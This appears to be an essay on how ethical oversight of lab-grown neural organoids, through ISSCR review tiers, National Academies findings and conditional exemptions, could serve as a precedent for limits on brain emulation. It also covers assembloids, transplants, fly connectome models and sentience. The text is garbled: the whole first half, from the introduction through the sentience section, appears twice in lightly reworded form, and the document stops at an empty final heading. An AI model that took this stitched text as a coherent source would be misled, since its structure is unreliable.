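# Oversight of lab-grown brain tissue as a precedent for graded limits on brain emulation

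## Lab-grown brain tissue and brain emulation

Neural organoids are small pieces of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells to study how the brain develops and how its diseases begin. Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, using measurements of its structure and activity. The two fields work very differently, but they share an ethical problem because either might someday produce something that can feel. Expert bodies have spent several years deciding how to oversee organoid research with that possibility in mind. Emulation has no comparable rules, so the organoid rules are a natural precedent to consider.

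### How scientists grow neural organoids

Researchers usually start with pluripotent stem cells, which can still turn into any tissue of the body. Some come from embryos donated after fertility treatment. Others begin as adult skin or blood cells, which laboratories reprogram to an embryo-like state. Researchers keep the cells in a liquid that supplies nutrients and growth factors, and the cells arrange themselves. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, traces the method to an experiment published in 2013, in which stem cells formed something like a rudimentary central nervous system, with separate regions resembling cortex, hindbrain and retina. Researchers can also steer the cells to form a single region, producing what they call a guided organoid.

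Lab-grown brain tissue develops slowly, at roughly the pace of a human brain. *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2025) describes cultures that run for hundreds of days. Most organoids in use resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, though a few kept for years have some features of a newborn's brain.

The main limit on a brain organoid is its size. An organoid in a dish lacks the working blood vessels that supply a developing brain, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding liquid, and they reach only a short way into the tissue. As the tissue thickens, the cells at the centre starve and die. Growth therefore stops at a few millimetres across, and a typical organoid is about the size of a lentil. The outer cells can live for as long as someone feeds them, so the lack of blood limits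 an organoid's size far more than its age.

The larger organoids contain one to two million neurons, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the record of the Asilomar Conference, a meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California in November 2025. A bee's brain has a comparable number. The Asilomar report gives the age of published cultures as nearly two years, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics report puts the oldest documented organoids at five years.

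### Getting round the size limit

Researchers can get past the limit by growing several organoids separately and joining them into an assembloid. Nerve fibres grow from one piece into the next and form working connections, so the connected tissue has more neurons even though each piece stays small. Several groups made the first assembloids in 2017. In a later one, researchers connected cortical tissue to muscle, and the muscle twitched when they stimulated the cortex. In 2025 a team joined four parts (sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical) to rebuild the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body to the brain. Most assembloids still have two to four parts, but speakers at the Asilomar Conference saw nothing to prevent larger ones.

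Transplanting organoids into animals solves the blood supply problem directly. In 2018 researchers placed human organoids in the brains of adult mice, and in 2022 others placed them in the brains of newborn rats. The grafts matured and connected with the host's blood vessels and neurons, more extensively in the newborn hosts. In the rats, the human tissue responded to stimulation, and its activity could influence the animal's behaviour. At least one study has used non-human primates as hosts.

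A transplant also gives the tissue a body and, through it, some contact with the world. Some groups supply that contact by wiring organoids to a computer instead. In one experiment that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes, a robot scanned Braille letters and turned each into a pattern of electrical pulses, which the researchers delivered to organoids. A machine-learning program then identified the letter from the resulting activity 61 per cent of the time with a single organoid and 83 per cent with data from several. A Swiss company already rents remote access to its living cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose how they intend to use them.

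### How brain emulation works

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) begins with a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent an answer. A true emulation of the person would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

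Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, usually with implanted electrodes or a protein that glows when a cell is active. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, run the whole network, and compare the result with the animal's recorded activity and behaviour.

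A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows what this means in practice. It covers more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection between any two neurons is, in effect:

strength = sign × number of synapses × W

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The number of synapses comes from the connectome. W is one number for the entire brain and the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 impulses a second made a neuron that controls the feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum. The model made 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent of them matched experiments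 on real flies.

This is a striking result for a model with one fitted number, but the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons fire only when something stimulates them. It has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change how a whole circuit behaves. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) includes those chemical signals among the requirements for a biologically faithful emulation, along with connections that grow and disappear, detailed models of each cell, and a virtual body.

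### How far emulation has come

An emulation milestone is the first working emulation of a given kind of brain. The table lists six in their usual order. The figures are as of autumn 2025 and come mostly from surveys by Zanichelli and colleagues and by Schons. These surveys don't include monkeys, so the monkey row gives a commonly cited neuron count for the rhesus macaque. The larval zebrafish follows the fly despite having slightly fewer neurons, because it is a vertebrate and its brain is more like ours.

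| Brain | Neurons (approx.) | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, several animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, both sexes | About 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | 70–80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | 1–2% |
| Monkey (rhesus macaque) | 6 billion | None complete | Well under 1% |
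| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Close to 0% |

No one has yet reached any of these milestones by the strict standard. The worm is the smallest case, and researchers have worked on it longest. Yet a leading model from 2024 includes only 136 of its 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl toward a chemical. Fish models mostly cover single circuits, such as the one behind the reflex that holds the animal steady in moving water. A well-known mouse model contains about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex, and its builders had to infer most of the wiring from statistics.

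The milestone in the human row cannot be judged by neuron count alone. A team under Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China has already run a model with 86 billion neurons, which needed 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But the model's wiring came from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, and MRI cannot show individual neurons or the connections between them. By neuron count alone, researchers would have reached the human milestone before the mouse one.

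Brain emulation is advancing fastest in flies. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, including the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Within days, people online had a virtual fly playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The best-known one had learned a single track of its game and made little use of what the fly could see. In more serious work at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, researchers showed a model that links the fly's wiring to a digital body with 96 leg muscles, according to the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

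Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combination walked very much like a real fly, although it was biologically meaningless, as the team intended. An emulation therefore has to be compared with the animal's recorded brain activity and with what happens when an experimenter silences or stimulates particular cells. The table shows that this is difficult because the fly has a complete brain map but few recordings from single neurons, while the fish has many such recordings but no complete map.

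### Sentience and consciousness

People often use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics defines sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. A creature has what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature. Seeing blue or hearing a bell would count, whether or not the experience is pleasant. Many experts don't distinguish the two and describe sentience as any capacity for feeling. Participants at the Asilomar Conference also spoke of "sentience or consciousness" without separating them.

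Some researchers also use the words more loosely. In 2022 a team reported that a flat layer of neurons had learned to play a simple video game, and called the culture sentient because it responded to incoming signals. Other scientists rightly objected. Responding to signals is not in itself a reason for moral concern, since automatic doors do it too.

Sentience matters morally because pain is bad for whoever feels it. If an organoid could suffer, researchers would have a reason not to hurt it, apart from the interests of cell donors and patients. It is harder to say whether consciousness matters morally without good or bad feelings. A being that saw colours but had no such feelings could not suffer, and on some views nothing done to it could wrong it. On other views, any kind of experience warrants some moral consideration. The distinction between consciousness and sentience might matter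 for emulation, because modellers often build one part of a brain, such as the visual system, and leave out the parts that produce good or bad feelings.

Scientists broadly agree that present organoids are not sentient. The Asilomar Conference report lists the reasons. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted, they also have no senses, no means of acting and no body whose internal state they must regulate. I would not rely on the first reason for long, because the four-part assembloid already joins thalamic tissue to cortical tissue, though in a far simpler arrangement than a brain's.

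## Lab-grown brain tissue and brain emulation

Neural organoids are small pieces of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells to study how the brain develops and how its diseases begin. Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works, using measurements of its structure and activity. Their daily work has little in common, but the two fields share an ethical problem because either might someday produce something that can feel. Expert bodies have spent several years deciding how to oversee organoid research with that possibility in mind. Emulation has no comparable rules, so the organoid rules are a natural place to look for a precedent.

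### How scientists grow neural organoids

Researchers usually start with pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body. Some come from embryos donated after fertility treatment, and others are adult skin or blood cells that laboratories have reprogrammed to an embryo-like state. Researchers keep the cells in a liquid that supplies nutrients and growth factors, and the cells then arrange themselves. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, traces the method to an experiment published in 2013, in which stem cells formed something like a rudimentary central nervous system, with separate regions resembling cortex, hindbrain and retina. Researchers can also steer the cells toward a single brain region to produce a tissue called a guided organoid.

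The tissue develops at roughly the same slow pace as a human brain. In *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies*, Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) describe cultures that run for hundreds of days. Most organoids in use resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics mentions reports of much older ones with some features of a newborn's brain.

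The main limit on an organoid is its size. Unlike a developing brain, an organoid in a dish has no working blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding liquid, and they soak in only a short way. As the tissue thickens, the cells at the centre die. Growth therefore stops at a few millimetres across, and a typical organoid is about as big as a lentil. The outer cells can live for as long as someone feeds them, so the lack of blood restricts an organoid's size far more than its age.

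The larger organoids contain one to two million neurons, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the Asilomar Conference's record of a November 2025 meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California. A bee's brain has a comparable number. The Asilomar report puts the age of published cultures at nearly two years, while the Nuffield Council puts the oldest documented organoids at five years.

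### Getting round the size limit

Researchers can get past the limit by growing several organoids separately and joining them into an assembloid. Nerve fibres grow from one piece into the next and form working connections, which link the neurons of all the pieces into a larger network although each piece stays small. Several groups made the first assembloids in 2017. In a later one, researchers connected cortical tissue to muscle, and the muscle twitched when they stimulated the cortex. In 2025 a team joined four parts (sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical) to rebuild the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body to the brain. Most assembloids still have two to four parts, but speakers at the Asilomar Conference saw nothing to prevent larger ones.

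Transplanting organoids into living animals solves the blood supply problem. In 2018 researchers placed human organoids in the brains of adult mice, and in 2022 others placed them in newborn rats. The grafts matured and connected to the host's blood vessels and neurons, more extensively when the host was newborn. In the rats, the human tissue responded to stimulation, and its activity could influence the animal's behaviour. At least one study has used non-human primates as hosts.

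A transplant also gives the tissue a body and, through it, some contact with the world. Some groups instead provide that contact by wiring organoids to a computer. In one experiment that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes, a robot scanned Braille letters and turned each into a pattern of electrical pulses, which the researchers delivered to organoids. A machine-learning program then identified the letter from the organoids' activity 61 per cent of the time with a single organoid and 83 per cent with data from several. A Swiss company already rents remote access to its living cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose how they intend to use them.

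### How brain emulation works

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) starts from a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably produce an invented answer. A true emulation of the person would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

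Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, usually with a protein that glows when a cell is active or with implanted electrodes. After the animal's death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, simulate the whole network, and compare the result with the animal's recorded activity and behaviour.

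A fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 shows what this means in practice. It covers more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection between any two neurons is, in effect:

strength = sign × number of synapses × W

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The number of synapses comes from the connectome. W is a single number for the entire brain and the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that controls the feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Of the model's 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent matched experiments on real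 flies.

This is a striking result for one fitted number, but the model leaves a lot out. Its neurons fire only when something drives them. It has no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change how a whole circuit behaves. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) requires a biologically faithful emulation to have those chemical signals, connections that grow and disappear, detailed models of each cell, and a virtual body.

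### How far emulation has come

An emulation milestone is the first working emulation of a given kind of brain. The table lists six, with figures as of autumn 2025, mostly from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. Neither survey covers monkeys, so that row gives a commonly cited count for the rhesus macaque. The larval zebrafish is listed after the fly, despite having fewer neurons, because it is a vertebrate and its brain is more like ours.

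| Brain | Neurons (approx.) | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, several animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, both sexes | About 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | 70–80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | 1–2% |
| Monkey (rhesus macaque) | 6 billion | None complete | Well under 1% |
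| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Close to 0% |

No one has reached any of these milestones by the strict standard. Even for the worm, the smallest case, a leading model from 2024 includes only 136 of the 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl toward a chemical. Fish models mostly cover single circuits, such as the one behind the reflex that holds the animal steady in moving water. One mouse model contains about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex, but its builders had to infer the connections from other kinds of data.

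Neuron count can be misleading in the human row. A team under Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China has already run a model with 86 billion neurons. It needed 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain time. But the wiring came from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, and MRI cannot show individual neurons or the connections between them. By neuron count alone, researchers would have reached the human milestone before the mouse one.

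Work on brain emulation is moving fastest in flies. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain and nerve cord, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Within two weeks, people online had a virtual fly playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with traceable code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly could see. In more serious work, researchers at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience showed a model that links the fly's wiring to a digital body with 96 leg muscles, according to the science journalist 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

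Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combination walked very much like a real fly, although the wiring came from an animal with no legs. A brain model therefore has to be compared with the living animal's recorded brain activity and with what happens when an experimenter silences or stimulates particular cells. The table shows why this is difficult. Researchers have a complete map of the fly's wiring but can record only a small share of its neurons at once, and for the fish the situation is nearly the reverse.

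### Sentience and consciousness

People often use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics defines sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. A creature has what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature. Seeing blue or hearing a bell would count, whether or not the experience is pleasant. Some experts treat the two as the same and describe sentience as any capacity for feeling. The Asilomar Conference report also uses the phrase "sentience or consciousness" without distinguishing the terms.

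The words also have looser uses. In 2022 a team reported that a flat layer of neurons had learned to play a simple video game, and called the culture sentient because it responded to incoming signals. Other scientists rightly objected. Automatic doors also respond to signals, and how we treat them raises no moral concern.

Sentience matters morally because pain is bad for whoever feels it. If an organoid could suffer, researchers would have a reason not to hurt it, independent of the interests of the cell donor or of patients who might benefit. Consciousness without any good or bad feeling is a harder case. A being that saw colours but was indifferent to them could not suffer. On some views nobody could wrong such a being, while on others it would deserve some consideration because it has experiences at all. The distinction between sentience and bare consciousness might matter for emulation,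 because modellers often build one part of a brain, such as the visual system, and leave out whatever makes things feel good or bad.

Scientists broadly agree that present organoids are not sentient. The Asilomar Conference report lists several reasons. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem to be essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless they are transplanted, they also have no senses, no means of acting and no body to regulate. The point about the thalamus may not hold for long, since the four-part assembloid already joins thalamic tissue to cortical tissue, though in a far simpler arrangement than a brain's. Small size is also weak evidence against sentience, because honeybees have fewer neurons than some complex organoids, and a growing number of scientists think bees may be sentient.

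There is less guidance on emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey. Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That is probably right about the demonstrations of 2026, but it does not settle whether a faithful emulation of a fly or a mouse would be conscious.

Organoid guidelines sort research into classes that range from reporting only to prohibition. They cover tissue that takes months to mature, stays in a particular laboratory and dies without feeding. An emulation may take years to build, but once it runs, anyone with the file and enough computing power can start another. It is unclear whether rules written for growing tissue can govern running software.

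## Review tiers and conditional exemption

A review tier is a class of research that needs a certain level of ethical review. Research in the lowest tier needs only ordinary laboratory approval, while the highest tier contains experiments that nobody should carry out. A conditional exemption frees research from extra review until some stated fact changes. Organoids in a dish are in the lowest tier under such an exemption, which lasts as long as they stay simple.

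### The ISSCR categories

The most influential tiers come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body. University committees use its guidelines to review projects, funders require or encourage compliance, and journals expect submitted papers to comply, though the guidelines are not law. *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), the chapter that covers organoids, sorts research into five categories.

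| Category | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Exempt from specialised oversight | Growing organoids in a dish; turning skin cells into stem cells |
| 1B | Researchers report the work, which normally needs no further review | Adding human stem cells to animal embryos that stay in a dish; making human eggs or sperm without attempting fertilisation |
| 2 | Allowed only after specialised review and approval | Research on human embryos; growing models of embryos from stem cells |
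| 3A | Not allowed for now, because it is unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues | Starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo |
| 3B | Prohibited, because it lacks a compelling scientific reason or most people consider it unethical | Reproductive cloning; placing a human embryo in an animal's uterus |

Specialised oversight is a review by scientists, ethicists, people who know the relevant law, and members of the public who do not work for the institution. None of them may take part in the research under review. They assess whether the science justifies the experiment, whether the team has the right skills, and whether another method would work. The ISSCR allows an existing committee to conduct the review if it has the expertise.

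Category 1A projects skip this process, but they still go through the ordinary committees for laboratory research. Category 1B researchers must also tell the oversight body what they are doing, though it normally takes no further action. The ISSCR intends this reporting to help oversight bodies spot work that may need full review later.

The ISSCR forbids work in both categories 3A and 3B. It says work in 3A could become acceptable once researchers have settled the safety and ethical questions, but doesn't say the same of 3B.

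### Where neural organoids fall

The ISSCR puts organoids in Category 1A, along with other cultures that model a single structure or stage of development. For brain tissue, it adds the reason that "at this time" it has "no biological evidence" of consciousness, pain or any other problem serious enough to call for specialised review. It also warns that ethical issues may arise as organoids become more complex "through long-term maturation or through the assembly of multiple organoids".

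The words "at this time" make the exemption conditional, but the ISSCR attaches no age, size or number of parts to its warning and asks researchers only to "be aware" of the issues. Category 1A excludes any organoid that belongs in a later category, but those categories deal with embryos, fetuses, eggs and sperm, and none mentions the possibility that tissue in a dish might feel something.

The society's August 2025 update revised only the guidance on embryo models, which are structures that imitate stages of an early embryo (ISSCR, 2025). The passage on neural organoids is unchanged since 2021 and so predates the grafts into newborn rats and the four-part assembloid.

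The Asilomar Conference report states that the ISSCR requires "only reporting" for organoids in a dish, regardless of complexity, which would put them in Category 1B. The guideline text is less demanding. It places organoids in 1A and merely recommends that researchers consult a committee about which category a new project belongs in. If researchers had to report organoid work, each institution would have a record of who was growing what.

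### Sorting four experiments

Four experiments, all close to things that laboratories have already done, show how the categories work.

A cortical organoid kept in a dish belongs in Category 1A, whether it is two weeks or two years old. The ISSCR's warning mentions long maturation, but the category has no age limit.

The four-part assembloid also belongs in Category 1A. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, point out that the ISSCR's working group treats certain "structured assembloids" as embryo models, which need Category 2 review. An assembloid with the head-to-tail layout of an embryo might count as one, but the sensory assembloid models a nerve pathway, so it stays exempt. Its resemblance to the pathway that carries pain doesn't affect its category.

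Next, suppose researchers place an organoid on a grid of electrodes and train it to control a video game, as was done with DishBrain, the flat culture that learned to play *Pong*. No ISSCR category mentions electrodes, computers or learning, so the trained organoid is also in Category 1A. Yet the training gives it crude forms of sensation and action, and the lack of both is one of the usual reasons for thinking that organoids cannot feel.

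Finally, Category 1A also formally includes grafting an organoid into the brain of an adult mouse, because it covers putting human cells into animals after birth. But a separate ISSCR recommendation calls for review by the institution's animal research committee, which must bring in reviewers who know stem cell or developmental biology. The committee weighs the likely benefits against the mouse's welfare and monitors its condition during the study.

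The old organoid, the assembloid and the trained organoid are thus all in the same tier as the simplest organoid, even though age, connections between brain regions and contact with the outside world are among the features that most concern ethicists. The mouse carrying human tissue gets more attention because it is an animal. Nobody would have had to check on the welfare of the same tissue if it had stayed in its dish.

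### Where the tiers came from

The practice of sorting biological research into three tiers is older than neural organoids. The National Academies, which advise the United States on science and medicine, give much of the history in *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021). They adopted guidelines for embryonic stem cell research in 2005 and last amended them in 2010. Those guidelines separate research that can go ahead under existing rules, research that needs additional review, and research that should not happen yet.

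Other bodies adopted the same structure. Germany's national ethics council applied it in 2011 to experiments that put human cells into animals. The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines proposed categories of embryo research that committees could allow, review or prohibit, as Clark and colleagues (2021) note in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*. Also in 2016, Britain's Home Office issued three-tier guidance on human material in animals. A National Academies committee recommended three tiers for human genome editing in 2017, and Canada's science funding agencies used them for stem cell research in 2018.

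The National Academies argue that review tiers spare uncontroversial projects from paperwork and let reviewers focus on difficult ones. They also argue that the top tier addresses the worry about a slippery slope by putting a barrier partway down. When science gets close to the barrier, people will know more and can set a better-justified limit.

In most of these schemes it is easy to tell which tier a project belongs in. The German council's tiers, for example, depend largely on the species receiving the human cells, which a reviewer can identify without a theory of consciousness. The council would accept transfers into mammals other than primates if the medical aim was important enough, the animals were past the embryonic stage and the usual welfare rules applied. It wanted a national committee to review transplants into the brains of non-human primates, and a ban on transplants into the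 brains of great apes.

The British guidance includes a much vaguer limit, which rules out giving a non-human primate so many human neural cells that its brain might change substantially and produce "human-like" behaviour. No instrument can measure that, so the Home Office left the decision to a national expert body. A vague limit can therefore work if someone is responsible for applying it.

### What the National Academies found in 2021

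The US National Institutes of Health and the Dana Foundation, a brain science charity, paid for the 2021 study. They wanted to know whether organoids, or animals with human brain cells, would deserve greater moral concern beyond certain thresholds. They asked, for example, how large or complex an organoid would have to be to attain "enhanced or human awareness". Eleven experts in science, ethics, law and social science spent about a year on the study.

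The sponsors asked the committee for findings and told it not to make recommendations, which limits how far the report can serve as a precedent. The committee could say when it thought organoids would need more oversight, but it could not propose how that oversight should begin or who should provide it. It also never gave a size or level of complexity in answer to the sponsors' question.

The committee concluded in Finding III.5 of the report's last chapter, *Findings of the Committee* (2021), that organoids are extremely unlikely, in the foreseeable future, to have anything scientists would now recognise as awareness, emotion or pain. For the time being, the committee saw no reason to give them more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish. It added that this judgement would need regular review as organoids became more complex.

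Findings IV.1 and IV.2 deal with testing. Researchers can record electrical activity in an organoid, but the committee did not think such recordings could settle whether it was conscious or in pain. Most existing tests depend on observing a whole animal's behaviour, so they cannot be used on an organoid in a dish. A mouse in distress, for example, may move less, eat differently or avoid other mice, and a vet can compare it with mice that have no human cells.

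In finding V.2, the committee made the exemption conditional, seeing no need for extra oversight of organoids "until and unless they become significantly more complex". In finding V.5, it thought that research on more complex organoids would benefit from ethical discussion beyond the review of single projects, preferably at national level. Its list of possible safeguards included pilot studies followed by a fresh evaluation, and designating a class of research that should not go ahead for now.

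Finding V.6 is that no national body in the United States was responsible for reviewing emerging science and its ethical implications. The ISSCR and similar groups occasionally did so on their own initiative. Every president from 1996 to 2016 had appointed a bioethics commission, but the last one ended in 2017. In finding V.7, the committee described the three-tier systems in other fields and their advantages. Following its instructions, it did not propose one for organoids.

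The report also has a chart that sorts example experiments into green, yellow and red levels of scrutiny under the American rules of the time. Green covers organoids grown from patients' cells to study disease. The yellow example is an organoid whose donor may not have consented to the work, and the red one is an organoid that violates the terms of the donor's consent. None of these examples depends on the organoid's complexity, although the committee named complexity in finding V.2 as what would make more oversight necessary. The chart treats grafts differently. Its yellow example for them is a large transplant into the cortex of a newborn macaque, which might alter the animal's behaviour.

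The committee illustrated the chart with an imaginary researcher who wants to grow organoids from the cells of people with severe depression. Her university's review board checks how she will obtain consent and protect the donors' privacy. Another committee may check where the cells came from, depending on the university and the type of stem cell. Safety rules cover any viruses or radioactive materials in her laboratory. The law never requires her to consider the condition of the organoids. The committee also found no country abroad with national laws or guidance on creating neural organoids, apart from broad rules for research on cells in a dish.

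Jackson (2024) explains in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* that British rules also mainly protect the person who donated the tissue. Scientists who have the donor's informed consent face comparatively few limits on how they use the tissue, unless they are working with embryos. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in Britain, similarly considers neural organoid research within its remit if the work involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026).

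### The argument for a conditional exemption

Neither the ISSCR nor the National Academies committee set out a complete argument for exempting organoids until they become more complex. It is possible to piece one together from what they wrote:

1. Extra review costs time and money, so research should undergo it only if it raises a concern that ordinary review does not cover.
2. For organoids in a dish, the main concern of that kind is that the tissue itself might feel something.
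3. Present organoids almost certainly feel nothing.
4. Organoids should therefore be exempt from extra review for now.
5. Much more complex organoids might feel something, and they should not be exempt.
6. If organoids come close to that level, someone will notice in time to end the exemption.
7. It is therefore safe to leave the exemption in place until then.

The case for exempting today's organoids is strong. It depends on the claim that they almost certainly feel nothing, which most experts accept but some dispute. Jackson describes a 2019 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience at which some American neuroscientists suggested that organoids might already have some form of consciousness and called for a halt to the research until there was a way to screen for it. Others, including Masanori Kataoka and colleagues, regard the issue as speculative and not pressing. Most writers on the subject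 fall somewhere between these positions.

The National Academies committee had no test for consciousness, so it based its confident judgement on anatomy. Organoids lack cell types, brain regions and organised circuits that scientists think consciousness requires. This is a reasonable basis for judging the organoids of 2021, but it weakens each time a laboratory adds one of the missing parts.

The ISSCR's appeal to a lack of biological evidence is weaker still, if it means only that nobody has detected consciousness. A lack of evidence is informative only if a sentient organoid would probably have produced some. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an organoid has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, and that the available tests miss sentience 95 per cent of the time but never give a false alarm. The chance that the organoid is sentient after a negative result is:

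(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0095

The negative result lowered the chance only from 1 per cent to about 0.95 per cent, so the argument has to depend mostly on anatomy.

The larger problem is that an exemption lasting "until" organoids become complex enough to matter assumes that someone will notice when they do. Neither the ISSCR nor the committee stated this, but the exemption is safe only if the assumption is true. Noticing would require a measure of complexity or a test for sentience, and a person whose job was to apply it.

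There is no agreed measure of complexity, and the committee did not explain what "significantly more complex" meant or which organoids it was comparing against. A reader could reasonably argue that an assembloid with four connected parts already meets the description, or that it does not, because a few million neurons are still a tiny fraction of the 86 billion in a human brain. Complexity also tends to grow in small steps, so each new project looks much like the one before, and there may never be an obvious moment to stop and reconsider.

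There is also no test for sentience, as the committee itself found, and the problem may persist. Jackson cites a warning by Jacob Jeziorski and colleagues that scientists will probably learn to build more complex organoids before they can detect experiences in them. If so, a rule that takes effect only after sentience is proven would come too late.

It is also hard to identify anyone who is looking for a trend. Because organoid work is exempt, researchers do not have to send it to the committees best placed to recognise one, though they can choose to ask for advice about whether a project is exempt. The National Academies committee found very little information about how stem cell committees operate, and noted that some consider only embryonic cells, while most organoids come from reprogrammed adult cells. The ISSCR reviews its guidelines, but participants at the Asilomar Conference counted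 just three substantial revisions in 18 years.

Even an attentive committee could miss the change, because it reviews one project at a time. Lewis and Holm describe this risk for embryo models. A laboratory could develop the components in separate exempt projects, none of which would obviously lead to an embryo model. They propose that researchers consult a committee when they plan to combine the components, but they would keep ordinary organoid research exempt. The problem is harder for neural organoids because the ISSCR categories also exempt joining several of them into an assembloid, so a committee might not see even the final step.

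A conditional exemption works like a permanent one if nobody can tell when the condition has changed. The most important gap is the lack of anyone to watch for that change, because neither a test for sentience nor a precise measure would be of much use without an observer. Unlike the other gaps, this one can be filled without a scientific breakthrough. Regulators can do without a test if they use a visible proxy, as the German council did with the species of the host animal. They can do without a precise measure if they authorise someone to make a judgement, as the Home Office did.

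There has been some progress on this. The Asilomar meeting took a fresh look at the question, though on its organisers' own initiative. In Britain, the chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group wrote in the Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* that oversight bodies lacked shared ethical parameters and clear guidance. The British Neuroscience Association then reported that a group of researchers, funders and professional bodies would write guidance. According to BNA (2026), it should cover sentience and ways of monitoring research.

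### The defence of the exemption

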